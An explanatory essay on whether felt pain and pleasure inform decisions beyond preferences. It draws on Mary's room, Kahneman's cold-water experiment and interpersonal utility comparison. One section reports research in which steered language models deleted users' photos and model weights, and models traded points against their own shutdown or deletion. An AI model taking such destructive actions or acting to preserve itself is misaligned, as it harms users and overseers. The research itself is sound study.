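# Whether knowing how good and bad states feel informs decisions beyond knowing preferences

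## What it means to know a preference and to know a feeling

Pain, nausea, relief and joy feel good or bad to whoever has them, so philosophers and psychologists call them valenced states. People who make decisions about such states, for themselves or for others, mostly go by preferences, meaning what someone chooses, what she would give up to avoid an outcome, and how much risk she would run to escape it. Whether preferences are enough is a question for philosophy of mind, decision theory and ethics. Someone could know everything about what people choose, trade off and report without ever having felt anything good or bad. Would she make worse decisions than someone who had, and if so, what would she be missing?

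An imaginary doctor has congenital insensitivity to pain, a real condition that leaves her unable to feel pain. She has mastered a completed science of pain, so she has nothing left to learn about nerves, brains, drugs or behaviour. She has one dose of a strong painkiller and two patients who need it, a man passing a kidney stone and a woman with a burned forearm. A colleague knows exactly the same science but has also felt a good deal of pain. It is natural to think he is better placed to decide who should get the dose, but it is much harder to say why.

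### What the doctor knows and what she lacks

To say that the doctor "doesn't know what pain is" runs several things together, and she has most of them.

The doctor has preference knowledge, meaning that she knows which options each patient would choose over others, at what odds and at what price. The man would accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to have the dose now, and the woman would accept one in five thousand. The doctor could know these figures, and all others like them, without any idea of the feelings behind them.

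The doctor also knows what lies behind these preferences. She has full functional knowledge, which means she knows everything that causes a state and everything the state causes, including choices, reports, memory and bodily responses. She knows which fibres are firing, how each pulse will climb, and what each patient will remember in a month. She also knows that the woman is wary of risk because she has two small children at home. Preference knowledge is one part of full functional knowledge, and the woman's reason for caution shows why the rest is useful. The odds don't measure how much the burn hurts compared with the stone, but someone who knew only the odds might suppose that it hurts a fifth as much.

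The doctor has never experienced the phenomenal character of pain, which is what it is like to be in pain, as opposed to what pain causes. (Philosophers also call such felt qualities "qualia".) Phenomenal character differs from valence. Seeing a red wall has a phenomenal character, but for most people it is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Even in pain, the two can occur separately. Hedda Hassel Mørch, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, draws on Nikola Grahek's work on pain asymbolia, a disorder in which people report pains that they have no inclination to avoid. Grahek concluded that ordinary pain combines a sensation with an unpleasantness, though it seems to be a single feeling. Patients with the reverse condition reportedly feel something unpleasant but cannot describe it any further. The unpleasantness is presumably what matters for a choice about painkillers.

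The doctor's functional knowledge could have let her predict every word her patients say, but believing them is a further step. Testimony about feeling is being told that a state feels bad, and how bad, without having felt it. It can also convey how feelings compare. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, allows that a person who had never seen colours could learn from a lecture that the experience of yellow is nearly as different from that of blue as white is from black. Similarly, the colleague can tell the doctor that a kidney stone is to a burn roughly what a burn is to a stubbed toe. The doctor then knows the order of the three pains and has a rough idea of the distances between them.

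Experiential knowledge is knowledge of how a state feels that a person can ordinarily gain only by having been in that state or a similar one. Yuri Cath's *Knowing What It Is Like* (2024) traces a puzzle about this knowledge to two conditions that both seem right. To know what an experience is like, a person must have had it and must also know an answer to the question "what is it like?" People can usually pass on answers by talking, but they cannot pass on experiences that way. Hearing a traveller describe the pyramids does not give the listener the experience of visiting them. So it seems that nobody can pass this knowledge on in words, although it looks like knowledge of an answer.

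Experiential knowledge may come in degrees. *Knowing what it's like* (2023) argues that such knowledge ranges from exact to approximate, so the philosopher David Lewis had some idea what Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, tastes like even though he never tried it. Most people would say he had none. Similarly, a doctor who had never felt pain but had been seasick and had grieved would have a fair idea of unpleasantness but none of burning. To avoid this complication, the doctor here has never felt anything bad at all. Having an experience also differs from knowing it. Daniel Shabasson's *Having Experience and Knowing Experience* (2024) distinguishes the state that is like something for a person from her awareness of it and her knowledge of what it is like. A man who passed a kidney stone last year is no longer in pain, but he knows how it felt, and that knowledge, rather than the past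 pain itself, could help him make a decision today.

### Mary, in colour and in pain

The doctor resembles Mary, a neurophysiologist whom Frank Jackson (1982) invented in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*. Mary lives in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and eventually acquires all the physical information there is about what happens when people see ripe tomatoes or the sky and use words like "red" and "blue". Then she leaves the room and sees colours. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns something. He concluded that her earlier knowledge was incomplete even though it included all the physical information, and that physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts, is therefore false.

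"Physical" has a very wide sense here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* article includes the whole network of causes and effects around colour vision, including behaviour, and even the results of psychological experiments, as long as the description avoids irreducibly mental terms. Mary therefore knows about colour what the doctor knows about pain. Jackson adds that her ignorance is not a failure of reasoning, since she will not say when she sees the tomato that she could have worked this out with a little more logic. A powerful imagination would not solve the problem either. If she had pictured red by a lucky guess, she still would not have known that red was like that, and if physicalism were true she should have known it without guessing.

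Jackson remarked that the same argument works for bodily sensations, and Mørch spells out the version for pain. Mary knows all the physical facts about pain but has never felt any, perhaps because her room is very safe and her health perfect, or because she was born unable to feel it. In the second case, she works out a cure, takes it, and burns her hand. She then seems to learn what pain is like. Mørch thinks she also learns why people try to avoid it, and bases a separate argument against physicalism on that.

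Almost everyone agrees that something happens to Mary. Shabasson comes close to denying it, since he holds that conscious experience of the kind at issue only seems to exist. Philosophers disagree about what she gains, and they have given four main answers. Each implies something different about what the doctor lacks as she stands between the two beds.

Jackson's own answer, which he later came to doubt, was that Mary learns a new fact. The fact that matters for his argument is about other people. When she sees the tomato, Jackson says, Mary realises that their experiences had always had a feature that was obvious to them but that she had not discovered in her research. She learns about a property of their experience, not what it is to be them. If that is right, the doctor is missing a fact about her patients, as she would be if she didn't know about an allergy. Such ignorance can spoil a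 decision, but it need not. Suppose that the hidden feature always varies with brain states she can measure, and that people who have felt both pains have told her which is worse. Then she can treat the feature as an unknown quantity that is reliably larger in one patient than in the other, and give the dose to the right patient despite missing the fact.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis answered that Mary gains abilities but learns no fact. Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognise the experience; Nemirow listed only imagining. An earlier note, Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, gives the reasoning in brief. To gain information is to rule out open possibilities, and tasting Vegemite rules out none. Lewis gives the example of a machine that stores descriptions and also makes templates of the patterns it encounters.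 Given a full description of a pattern it has never encountered, it has no template and so cannot recognise the pattern, yet it lacks no information, or lacks it only "in usable form". On this view, the doctor has all the relevant information about her patients on file, but she is slower than her colleague and may have to calculate what he can imagine. Jackson objected that Mary might recall a lecture on scepticism about other minds and begin to worry whether she really knows what others experience. Her abilities are not in doubt while she worries, he argued, so she must be worrying about a fact. He granted that this is no proof. The objection does show how the two views would differ on the ward. If Jackson is right, the doctor could get something wrong about the burned woman even with perfect files.

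Most physicalists prefer to say that Mary acquires a new concept of an old fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with John, who is in Amsterdam and has forgotten that he is John. He may know that John is in Amsterdam and still believe that he himself is in Venice. When he finds out where he is, he gains knowledge, but many philosophers would say that he learns no new fact. Brian Loar held that Mary's new concept of red is an ability to recognise the experience when it recurs. In David Papineau's version, the concept contains a copy of the experience, so that to think of pain in this way is to have a trace of pain in mind. On this account, a new concept can change what someone does even if the facts stay the same. Mørch retells John Perry's story of following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realises that the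 bag is in his own trolley and stops at once. Knowing that "Perry is making a mess" would not have stopped him unless he knew that he was Perry. Likewise, after burning her hand, the doctor might cross the room faster in response to facts she had known for years. But Perry already wanted not to make a mess. If the doctor didn't already want to spare her patients, it isn't clear that a new way of thinking about their pain would help.

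Finally, Mary may gain acquaintance, a direct awareness of a thing that some philosophers hold to be a kind of knowledge distinct from believing truths about it. The idea goes back to Bertrand Russell. According to the encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument*, Earl Conee applied it to Mary, holding that knowing an experience in this way requires the most direct awareness possible, and that the most direct way to apprehend a quality is to experience it. Michael Tye later defended a mixed view in which acquaintance is only one ingredient. Acquaintance is neither a learned fact nor a skill, so if it is all that the doctor lacks, her reasoning about the dose is not missing a premise. It could still matter by giving her colleague a stronger justification for believing that pain is bad, since he has felt pain and she has only been told about it. But people are acquainted only with their own experiences,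 so the colleague is no more acquainted with the woman's burn than the doctor is. He is acquainted with his own burns and assumes that hers is similar.

### What a decision needs knowledge for

Whether a gap in the doctor's knowledge affects her decision depends on what the decision requires. She has to predict what will happen if she gives the dose to one patient or the other, rank those outcomes from better to worse, be moved to act on the ranking, and be able to justify what she did. Knowledge she doesn't need for one of these tasks may be essential for another.

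Knowledge of preferences and their functional surroundings is most useful for predicting behaviour. In a 1958 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Herbert Feigl described a Martian without compassion or piety who watches humans commemorate an armistice. Feigl assumed for the sake of argument that human behaviour is completely predictable, so the Martian foresees every solemn face and every word. Yet it lacks the imagery and empathy that depend on having had such feelings. The doctor is in the Martian's position, and she predicts behaviour as well as her colleague does. This is true by stipulation. Actual doctors have nothing like a finished science of pain, and having felt pain may give them a real advantage. Lewis counted prediction among the abilities that experience brings. Someone who knows the taste of Vegemite can easily tell, by imagining it, whether he would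 eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. The doctor would reach the same forecast, but she would need a large computation to do so.

Even a perfect forecast of two bad nights does not settle which is worse. If the man will groan until four and the woman will lie silent until six, the doctor still needs a way to rank their nights. She could use the patients' own preferences, or she could use how bad each pain is, as far as she can judge from their testimony. These methods may nearly always agree, but they are distinct, and a person can ask of either whether it is the right one.

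Someone who ranks one state as worse than another may still not be motivated to act on that ranking. The doctor may conclude that the man's night is worse and do nothing. Some would expect Feigl's Martian to do nothing too, because it has no empathy. But people help strangers out of duty or habit, or for a salary, and it is not obvious that any of these motives requires a memory of pain.

To justify the allocation, the doctor must give a reason that holds up, for example to the woman's husband, who wants to know why the other patient got the dose. "He would have taken a greater risk for it" and "his pain was worse" are different kinds of reason. An explanation can be mistaken for a justification here, but Mørch distinguishes the psychological question of why people avoid pain from the normative question of why they should avoid it and why nobody should inflict it. Guy Kahane holds that a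 first experience of pain teaches this normative knowledge as well. The doctor's complete scientific knowledge doesn't obviously include it, though she may have acquired it another way, as people acquire most of their moral beliefs.

The four jobs also look different when the pain will be one's own. Suppose someone offers the doctor the cure that Mary took. Pain protects people from injury, so she has reason to accept, but she has to weigh that against a lifetime of headaches and burned fingers. Both the feelings and the preferences at stake are hers, but she formed her current preferences without ever having felt pain. Anyone, including her, can only predict what she would choose afterwards, though she can do that very well. She cannot run Lewis's imaginative experiment to see how the prospect strikes her, because she doesn't know what pain feels like.

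With the two patients, the doctor has the opposite difficulty, and the cure alone would not remove it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin's story of Marianna to split Mary's discovery into two steps. Marianna leaves her black-and-white quarters for a room with coloured chairs and abstract paintings, but no bananas and no sky. She now knows several colours by sight, but she doesn't know which of them other people see when they look up on a clear day, and may guess red. She finds out only when she sees the sky herself. The doctor could go through the same stages with pain. If she took the cure and felt a cramp, a burn and an electric shock in an unlabelled series, she would know what three pains feel like, but not which of them is most like the pain of the stone. Choosing for someone else always requires this further step, from knowing what a feeling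 is like to knowing that the other person has it. The colleague has to take this step too, and may get it wrong. A man who once shrugged off a mild burn could be a worse judge of the pain in the woman's forearm than a doctor who has never felt pain and relies on the evidence.

### Two meanings of "epiphenomenal"

Some philosophers would say that the feeling of pain is epiphenomenal, which usually means that physical events cause it but it causes nothing. On this view, a brain state makes the patient cry out, and the hurtfulness only accompanies the brain state. Jackson defended a cautious form of this view in 1982, on which the felt qualities of experience make no difference to the physical world. Feelings could also be called epiphenomenal to a decision, meaning that knowing them would make no difference to the choice. This second claim could be true or false whatever feelings cause. Shabasson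 similarly says that whether experiences cause anything is independent of whether they explain anything.

Decision theory has an exact version of the second claim. The value of information is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of the best choice available without learning it. If no answer would change the choice, the value is zero. Suppose the doctor puts the good of treating the stone at 10 units and expects the good of treating the burn to be well below that. Before deciding, she could take the cure and touch a hot pan (assume that this has no downside). If doing so could raise her estimate for the burn to 9 at most, she would give the dose to the man with the stone regardless, so touching the pan has no value for this decision. If there is a one in ten chance that her estimate would rise to 12, and otherwise it would stay under 10, then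 touching the pan is worth a tenth of the difference between 12 and 10, or 0.2 units. The calculation is the same whether the hurtfulness of pain makes people scream or only the underlying brain state does.

Whether a feeling has effects and whether knowing how it feels informs decisions are separate questions. Suppose a hospital's rules give the last dose to whoever arrived first. Pain may have many effects on that ward, including screaming, but knowing how it feels won't affect who gets the dose. People also often act on beliefs about things that had no effect on them. In an example Jackson uses for another purpose, a man reads in *The Times* that Spurs won and concludes that *The Telegraph* has reported it too, though neither paper gets its results from the other. If he is betting on what *The Telegraph* reports, he now knows which way to bet, even though its report has had no effect on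 him.

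## Where preferences and feelings come apart

The doctor can't always work out from her patients' choices how their states compare. If a man would rather repeat Monday's procedure than Tuesday's, she might infer that Tuesday's hurt more. That inference assumes that people always prefer whatever feels better, and psychologists have found cases in which they don't. Philosophers have also imagined creatures that have plenty of preferences but no good or bad feelings.

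### Four kinds of utility

Economists usually define utility by choice. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices rank options by the expected value of those numbers, and it doesn't measure the feelings behind the choices. Jeremy Bentham had earlier used the word to mean pleasure and the avoidance of pain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his collaborators kept both senses and added two more. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an episode feels as it happens. Remembered utility is how good or bad the person later judges it to have been, and predicted utility is how good or bad they expect a future episode to be.

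Experience, memory, prediction and choice can all differ over a single filling. Suppose a woman in a dentist's chair feels discomfort of 6 out of 10 for twenty minutes. A month later she remembers it as a 3. The next tooth is further back, so she expects a 4, and she turns down a £40 sedative that she would have bought at once in the chair. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, say that people usually predict how something will feel mostly from their memories of similar things, and choose based on that prediction. An error in memory therefore affects the choice. Someone who knew only that the woman refused the sedative would conclude that fillings don't bother her much.

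To call a memory of an episode faulty, one needs a standard for how good or bad the whole episode was. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) discuss the simplest standard, which is to add up how bad each moment was. Nine painful injections are then worse than seven by the pain of two injections. If d(t) is the discomfort at time t, the badness of the episode is the integral of d(t) over its length, so any extra stretch in which d(t) is above zero makes the episode worse. Someone who doubts that badness adds up this way may still accept a weaker rule called temporal monotonicity, on which adding moments of misery to an episode always makes it worse.

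People's judgments break this rule. In a 1992 study that Kahneman and colleagues describe, participants read lists of discomfort ratings that another person had supposedly made every five minutes. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it adds five more minutes of discomfort. The longer series has a higher total (19 versus 15) but a lower average of the worst and last ratings (6 versus 8). A combination of those two ratings accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, and the length of the episode accounted for only 3 per cent more.

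The participants in that study had felt none of the discomfort they were judging, so a distorted memory of pain cannot explain their answers. People who are present at a painful event judge it in the same way. During colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes, patients rated their discomfort every minute and then judged the procedure as a whole. The worst and last ratings predicted these overall judgments well, and the duration made no significant difference. The doctors and nurses in the room, who had not seen the ratings, also neglected duration.

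### The cold-water experiment

Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether people would choose more pain over less for themselves. They paid 32 male students at the University of California $10 each to put a hand in cold water. In the short trial, a student kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then another 30 seconds while hidden pumps warmed the water to about 15°C. The experimenters varied the order of the trials and which hand went first. Throughout, the student turned a dial to show his discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14.

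At the end of the first minute, the average reading was 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one, so the two had been about equally bad. In the last half-minute of the long trial, the average fell by 2.65, to about 5.7, which was still distinctly unpleasant. The students had been told to expect a third trial, which never took place, and the experimenter asked which of the first two they wanted to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the long one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 chose the long trial.

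The long trial contained everything in the short one plus half a minute of discomfort averaging roughly 7 points, if the discomfort fell steadily, so it was clearly worse by the adding-up standard. But the average discomfort of its worst and last moments was about 7, against 8.4 for the short trial. The students' choices fit this second calculation. Of the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no improvement.

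Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. None of the students mentioned an advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. On average, they wrongly said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall and had been less cold at its coldest. Not knowing the durations doesn't explain this, since only six thought the long trial was shorter and nine saw no difference. The researchers also doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have turned it down to keep a hand in slowly warming water.

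This case is good but not conclusive. The experimenters never offered the towel. The students compared the trials after choosing, so some may have adjusted their answers to justify their choice. A student could also say that he cares how an unpleasant episode ends as well as how much discomfort it contains, just as he would prefer a quarrel to end in an apology even if it lasted longer. For him, temporal monotonicity is a disputable view about what makes an episode bad, so he hasn't broken a rule of logic by rejecting it. That defence is weaker for a student who honestly believed that the long trial hurt less, because he picked the wrong trial by his own standard.

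The dispute matters in practice when a doctor can choose how a procedure ends. Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong a painful procedure so that it ends more gently, knowing that their patients will suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments pose no serious ethical dilemma, though they may upset some unreflective assumptions about pain. Part of the problem seems to go away if the benefits of a gentler ending are considered separately from the pain. If a gentler ending makes a patient more likely to come back for a screening that could save her life, that is a reason to prolong the procedure even though it adds pain.

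Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would consent in advance to extra pain for the sake of a better memory, but that most patients who had been through both versions of the procedure would ask for the longer one. They left open which preference a doctor should follow.

The doctor who has never felt pain could have seen from the dial readings alone that the long trial involved more discomfort. Most of the students got this wrong when asked, even though they had felt both trials within the hour.

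### Wanting and liking

In the cold-water experiment, people made a mistake when they looked back on the experience. Pursuit can also fail to match pleasure while the pleasure is happening, as the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson showed in rats. When they destroyed nearly all of the dopamine in the relevant parts of a rat's brain, the rat stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when they put sugar solution in its mouth, it still licked its lips, as healthy rats and human babies do when they taste something sweet. In later experiments, drugs that increase dopamine activity made rats work harder for sugar without making them lick their lips any more when they got it.

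Berridge and Robinson distinguish "wanting" from "liking". Wanting depends heavily on dopamine, whereas liking depends more on small areas of the brain that respond to opioids. The two normally occur together, which is why they look like one thing. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, cites this research as a reason not to equate pleasure with the motivation to pursue something. He adds that a person can strongly desire something, get it, know they have it, and feel little or no pleasure, as plausibly happens in some addictions.

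Suppose two equally rich men ask a doctor for the same pill. One has an addiction and would pay £200 for it, and the other has a burn and would pay £50. Ranking them by preference puts the man with the addiction first. Ranking them by how they feel might put the man with the burn first, if the pill would give him a night's relief and do almost nothing for the other man except end his craving. But craving and withdrawal can be miserable, so the pill might relieve a great deal of suffering even if it gives no pleasure. The doctor has to find out how both men feel before and after taking the pill, which she can't learn from what they would pay.

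The rats' lip-licking is a response that usually accompanies pleasure in humans, but concluding that the rats enjoy the sugar requires a further inference. So the experiments show that there are at least two functional systems where someone looking only at the rats' choices might infer one. The doctor's full functional knowledge includes both systems, and she can tell them apart without having enjoyed anything.

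### Preferences with no feelings behind them

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers imagines an extreme case, conscious beings who have goals but experience nothing as pleasant or unpleasant. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan sees colours and hears music. It may want to prove a theorem and accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of death to finish the proof. The man with the kidney stone would accept the same risk for a painkiller, but only he is trying to escape something that feels bad.

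A long enough list of the Vulcan's preferences would give the doctor a clue about whether it felt anything unpleasant. Williams points out that people act to change their experiences as well as the world, for example by taking a pill for a headache without treating its cause. A Vulcan with a damaged knee would pay to have the knee repaired, but it wouldn't pay to remove unpleasantness, because it would feel none. The clue isn't proof, because the Vulcan's purchases could still look like those of a person in pain. It might buy a painkiller because a neutral sensation in its knee was distracting it from the theorem, just as someone might stop a ticking clock that she didn't find unpleasant.

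Chalmers thinks that Vulcans matter morally even though they have no valenced states. The opposing view, often called sentientism, holds that a being matters only if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. McClelland (2026) assumes this view in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, reasoning that if nothing is good or bad for the Vulcan to experience, it is hard to see how anyone could benefit or harm it. Luke Roelofs (2023) takes a middle position in *Sentientism, Motivation, and Philosophical Vulcans*, arguing that what matters is consciousness that motivates, meaning any conscious state that presents its subject with reasons to act. Pleasure and suffering do this, but so might a conscious desire that feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. On this view, a Vulcan that consciously cares about its theorem would matter, but a being that was merely aware of colours and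 sounds, and to whom nothing seemed worth doing, would not.

This disagreement affects what the doctor needs to know when she has to choose between a Vulcan's theorem and a human's pain. A sentientist would say that only one of them has anything at stake, so she must find out which of them can suffer. On Roelofs's view, she must find out whether the Vulcan's goals are conscious, and if they are, she still has two claims to weigh. If satisfying preferences is all that matters, she only has to compare the odds. The same list of choices supports a different decision under each moral view, and she can't tell from the list which view is correct.

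### Language models that trade points against pain

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make choices that are easy to record, but whether the models feel anything is disputed. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling and colleagues (2024) adapted a test from animal research. An animal that endures a harsher temperature to reach tastier food seems to weigh one against the other, and biologists treat this as some evidence, though not conclusive, that it feels pleasure and pain.

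The researchers asked nine models to choose 1, 2 or 3 in a game. Each number was worth that many points, and the stated goal was to score as many as possible. In one version, the prompt said that choosing 3 would also bring a momentary feeling of pain. In the other, it said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The researchers varied the intensity, either on a scale from 1 to 10 or in words ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure, and ran each prompt 50 times. When the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure, all nine models chose 3 every time.

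Keeling and colleagues found that in four models, most answers switched away from 3 once the pain or pleasure passed some threshold. Command R+ switched for both pain and pleasure on both scales. GPT-4o switched for pleasure on both scales but for pain only when the prompt used numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched for pain on both scales and never for pleasure, and GPT-4o mini switched only for pleasure described in words. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain however mild it was, which the researchers thought might result from safety training. Oddly, Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but chose 3 again when the pain was "excruciating", perhaps because it had misread the scale.

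Keeling and colleagues do not infer that any of these models feels anything. Trade-offs are evidence of feeling in animals partly because animals have evolved bodies and nervous systems, and because other evidence also suggests that they feel. An animal that weighs heat against food also combines information from different senses, whereas the models only combined pieces of text. The models could represent how strongly pain motivates people, and use this to imitate human choices, without being motivated by pain themselves. The researchers conclude that the models are not yet serious candidates for sentience but that the question deserves further research.

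Later studies have examined whether models make similar choices in other settings and what produces those choices. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, kept the game but replaced pain with outcomes a model could actually face, such as deletion, shutdown or a loss of computing power, and pleasure with free time. They tested eight models on six such outcomes. Of the 48 combinations, 26 showed no detectable trade-off and only five met the standard for coherent preferences (the paper's introduction gives a slightly lower figure). So a model that gives up points to avoid something called "pain" may have no settled preferences about its own future.

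Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, examined the internal activity of one model, Gemma-2-9B, as it played the original game. They could use this activity to tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly, starting in the model's earliest layers. Much of this could simply reflect the words, since a crude count of words and word pairs also did well. But when they pushed the activity in later layers along the direction that separates pleasure from pain, the balance between choosing 2 and choosing 3 shifted. The model was therefore using something related to pain and pleasure when it chose. This finding concerns how the model made its choice, and it is compatible with the imitation that Keeling and colleagues described.

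In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) identified a pattern of activity linked to pain in 25 models. It responded to harm aimed at the model but not to suffering the model observed in a user. When they strengthened the pattern in some Qwen 2.5 models, the models pressed buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or their own weights in 51 to 94 per cent of trials, compared with at most 5 per cent otherwise. They pressed them even when they were offered nothing in return. Pain typically prompts animals to escape, but the researchers conclude that this pattern seems to disrupt the avoidance of harm more than it produces attempts to escape.

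Williams reviews several claims to have found valence in language models, and he thinks the evidence so far is insufficient. In one study, Ren and colleagues claim to measure models' "experienced utility", a term they take from Kahneman. They inserted transcripts of two conversations into a model's context as if it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. This is closer to what Kahneman called remembered utility, and the model may never have had those conversations. The researchers also gave models a way to end a conversation, and the models tended to use it more in the conversations they rated as worse. Williams notes that the models might have learned that some topics are inappropriate, which would explain both the low ratings and the early exits.

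McClelland proposes to set consciousness aside and ask whether an AI has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. He compares this to colour vision in sharks, which have only one type of cone cell and so cannot tell colours apart. People can conclude that sharks don't experience colour without knowing whether sharks experience anything. Similarly, an AI with no states of the relevant kind could not suffer, even if it were conscious. An AI that did have such states might be able to suffer, and McClelland recommends not building systems like that. He answers the objection that an unconscious feeling is a contradiction by saying that the test only needs states that *would* feel good or bad if they were conscious.

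The proposal is most useful for ruling out suffering, and even that use depends on a theory of valence. Researchers have a fairly clear idea of what the eye has to do before a creature can experience colour, but a much less clear idea of what a state has to do before it would hurt. If pain is unpleasant partly because of how it feels, and not only because of what it makes a creature do, researchers could know everything about a state's function and still not know whether it would hurt if it were conscious.

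### Which gaps measurement can close

The doctor could correct for the errors in the cold-water experiment and in addiction without ever having felt anything. She needs patients' ratings during the episode, not only their later judgments or choices. For patients who can't speak, she could use facial expressions and brain activity, once researchers have matched these to the reports of people who can. Somebody has to have felt the pain for this to work, but it needn't be her. She should ask how unpleasant a sensation is as well as how strong it is, since people with pain asymbolia report pain that doesn't bother them. She can trust comparisons within one patient more than those between two, because one patient may rate a pain 8 that another would rate 5.

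Ratings can't settle whether an hour of pain that ends gently is better or worse than 50 minutes that end badly. The answer depends on how moments of pain contribute to the badness of the whole experience. Having felt pain doesn't settle the question either, since 22 students chose the long trial and ten chose the short one after they had all felt the same water.

Ratings also can't show that there is any feeling to rate. A patient's pain rating of 8 is good evidence of pain because we already have good reason to think that patients have feelings. When a language model rates its happiness at 7, we are still unsure whether it has any feelings. The colleague's experience of pain doesn't make him any better than the doctor at judging whether Gemma-2-9B is in pain.

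The dial shows that the long trial was worse than the short one, but not how much a minute at 8 matters. She might have to decide how much of the hospital's budget to spend on preventing such minutes when the money could pay for hearing aids instead. She could ask patients what they would give up to avoid the pain, but their answers would be preferences, and would depend on the same kind of memory that misled the students. To check those answers, she would want another way of judging how bad an 8 is. Her colleague may think he has one because he remembers being at 8, but he too may remember mainly the worst moment and the last.

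## Comparing the strength of feelings between people

Even a patient who never misjudges her own pain can only rate it on her own scale. The doctor has one dose and two patients, so she has to compare the pain of Ann, the woman with the burned forearm, with that of Ben, the man with the kidney stone. To see how far their choices could help the doctor, suppose for now that both patients care only about how the night will feel and are never wrong about it.

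### What choices leave open

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between gambles meet four consistency conditions has a utility function. The doctor could construct one for Ben. She assigns 0 to a night without treatment and 3 to a night with the dose, then asks him about a weaker tablet. If Ben thinks the tablet is exactly as good as a one-in-three chance of the dose, it gets a third of 3, which is 1. For Ann, she assigns 0 and 4 to the same two nights. Ann thinks the tablet is as good as a three-in-four chance of the dose, so it gets 3.

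The patients supplied only the fractions, and the doctor chose the 0, the 3 and the 4, much as Celsius chose to put a hundred degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water. If U is a utility function for Ben, then so is a + bU, for any number a and any positive number b. A gamble with expected value E under U has expected value a + bE under the new function, so all the gambles stay in the same order. No other function represents Ben's preferences, because once the doctor has chosen numbers for two outcomes, his choices determine the numbers for the rest. So his choices determine his utility function except for its zero and its unit.

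If we multiply all Ben's numbers by ten, no treatment is still 0, the tablet is 10 and the dose is 30. He still prefers an even chance of the dose to the tablet, because 15 is more than 10 just as 1.5 is more than 1, and all his other choices stay the same. But the change matters if the doctor wants to give the dose to whoever benefits more. With the original numbers, Ann benefits more, gaining 4 to Ben's 3, but with the new ones Ben does, because he gains 30. The doctor could get more fractions by asking Ben about more gambles, but his answers would never give her a reason to prefer one set of numbers to the other.

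In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes between comparing people's gains and comparing how well off they are. He explains that a utilitarian who adds up benefits needs a common unit but not a common zero. Someone who gives priority to the worst off, as John Rawls did, needs to know whether Ann or Ben would be worse off without treatment. Adding 100 to all Ben's numbers could change that answer, though he would still gain 3 from the dose. Harsanyi also shows that if we could compare how well off people are, we could compare their gains. Suppose the doctor could find two situations, perhaps a quiet evening and a particular toothache, in each of which Ann and Ben were equally well off. The difference in well-being between the two situations would then be the same for both people, and she could use it to convert Ben's units into Ann's.

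Two people can check their thermometers in the same water, but in 1957 R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa complained that utility has no such "outside thing" for both to measure. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, try to construct a common unit from preferences. Roughly, if an extra unit of some good always raises everyone's utility by the same number, whatever else they have, that good can serve as the common unit. But more than one good may qualify, and different units generally lead to different decisions. Suppose Ann would give up £40 or two hours' sleep for a dose of painkiller, and Ben would give up £30 or three hours. Ann then gains more from the dose if the unit is pounds, but Ben gains more if it is hours of sleep. We can't tell from either comparison who is in more pain, and Caradonna and Raines do not claim that their units measure what people actually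 feel.

### Robbins's denial and Harsanyi's reply

Economists used to argue that a pound does more good to a poor man than to a rich one. In 1932 Lionel Robbins objected that science cannot support this kind of comparison, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction. Many economists accepted this, and Scarantino, in *Values in Economic Science*, describes how a new welfare economics emerged in 1939 that did without such comparisons. Robbins's position may have been milder than his reputation suggests. An article in Mises Wire, an outlet that favours the stricter view, points out that his 1938 reply to the economist Roy Harrod did not dismiss the comparisons as meaningless. In that reply, reprinted as Robbins (1997) in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he described the practical implications of their disagreement as very slender. On this reading, the doctor may treat Ann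 and Ben as equally capable of suffering and give the dose accordingly, but she can't claim to have discovered that they are.

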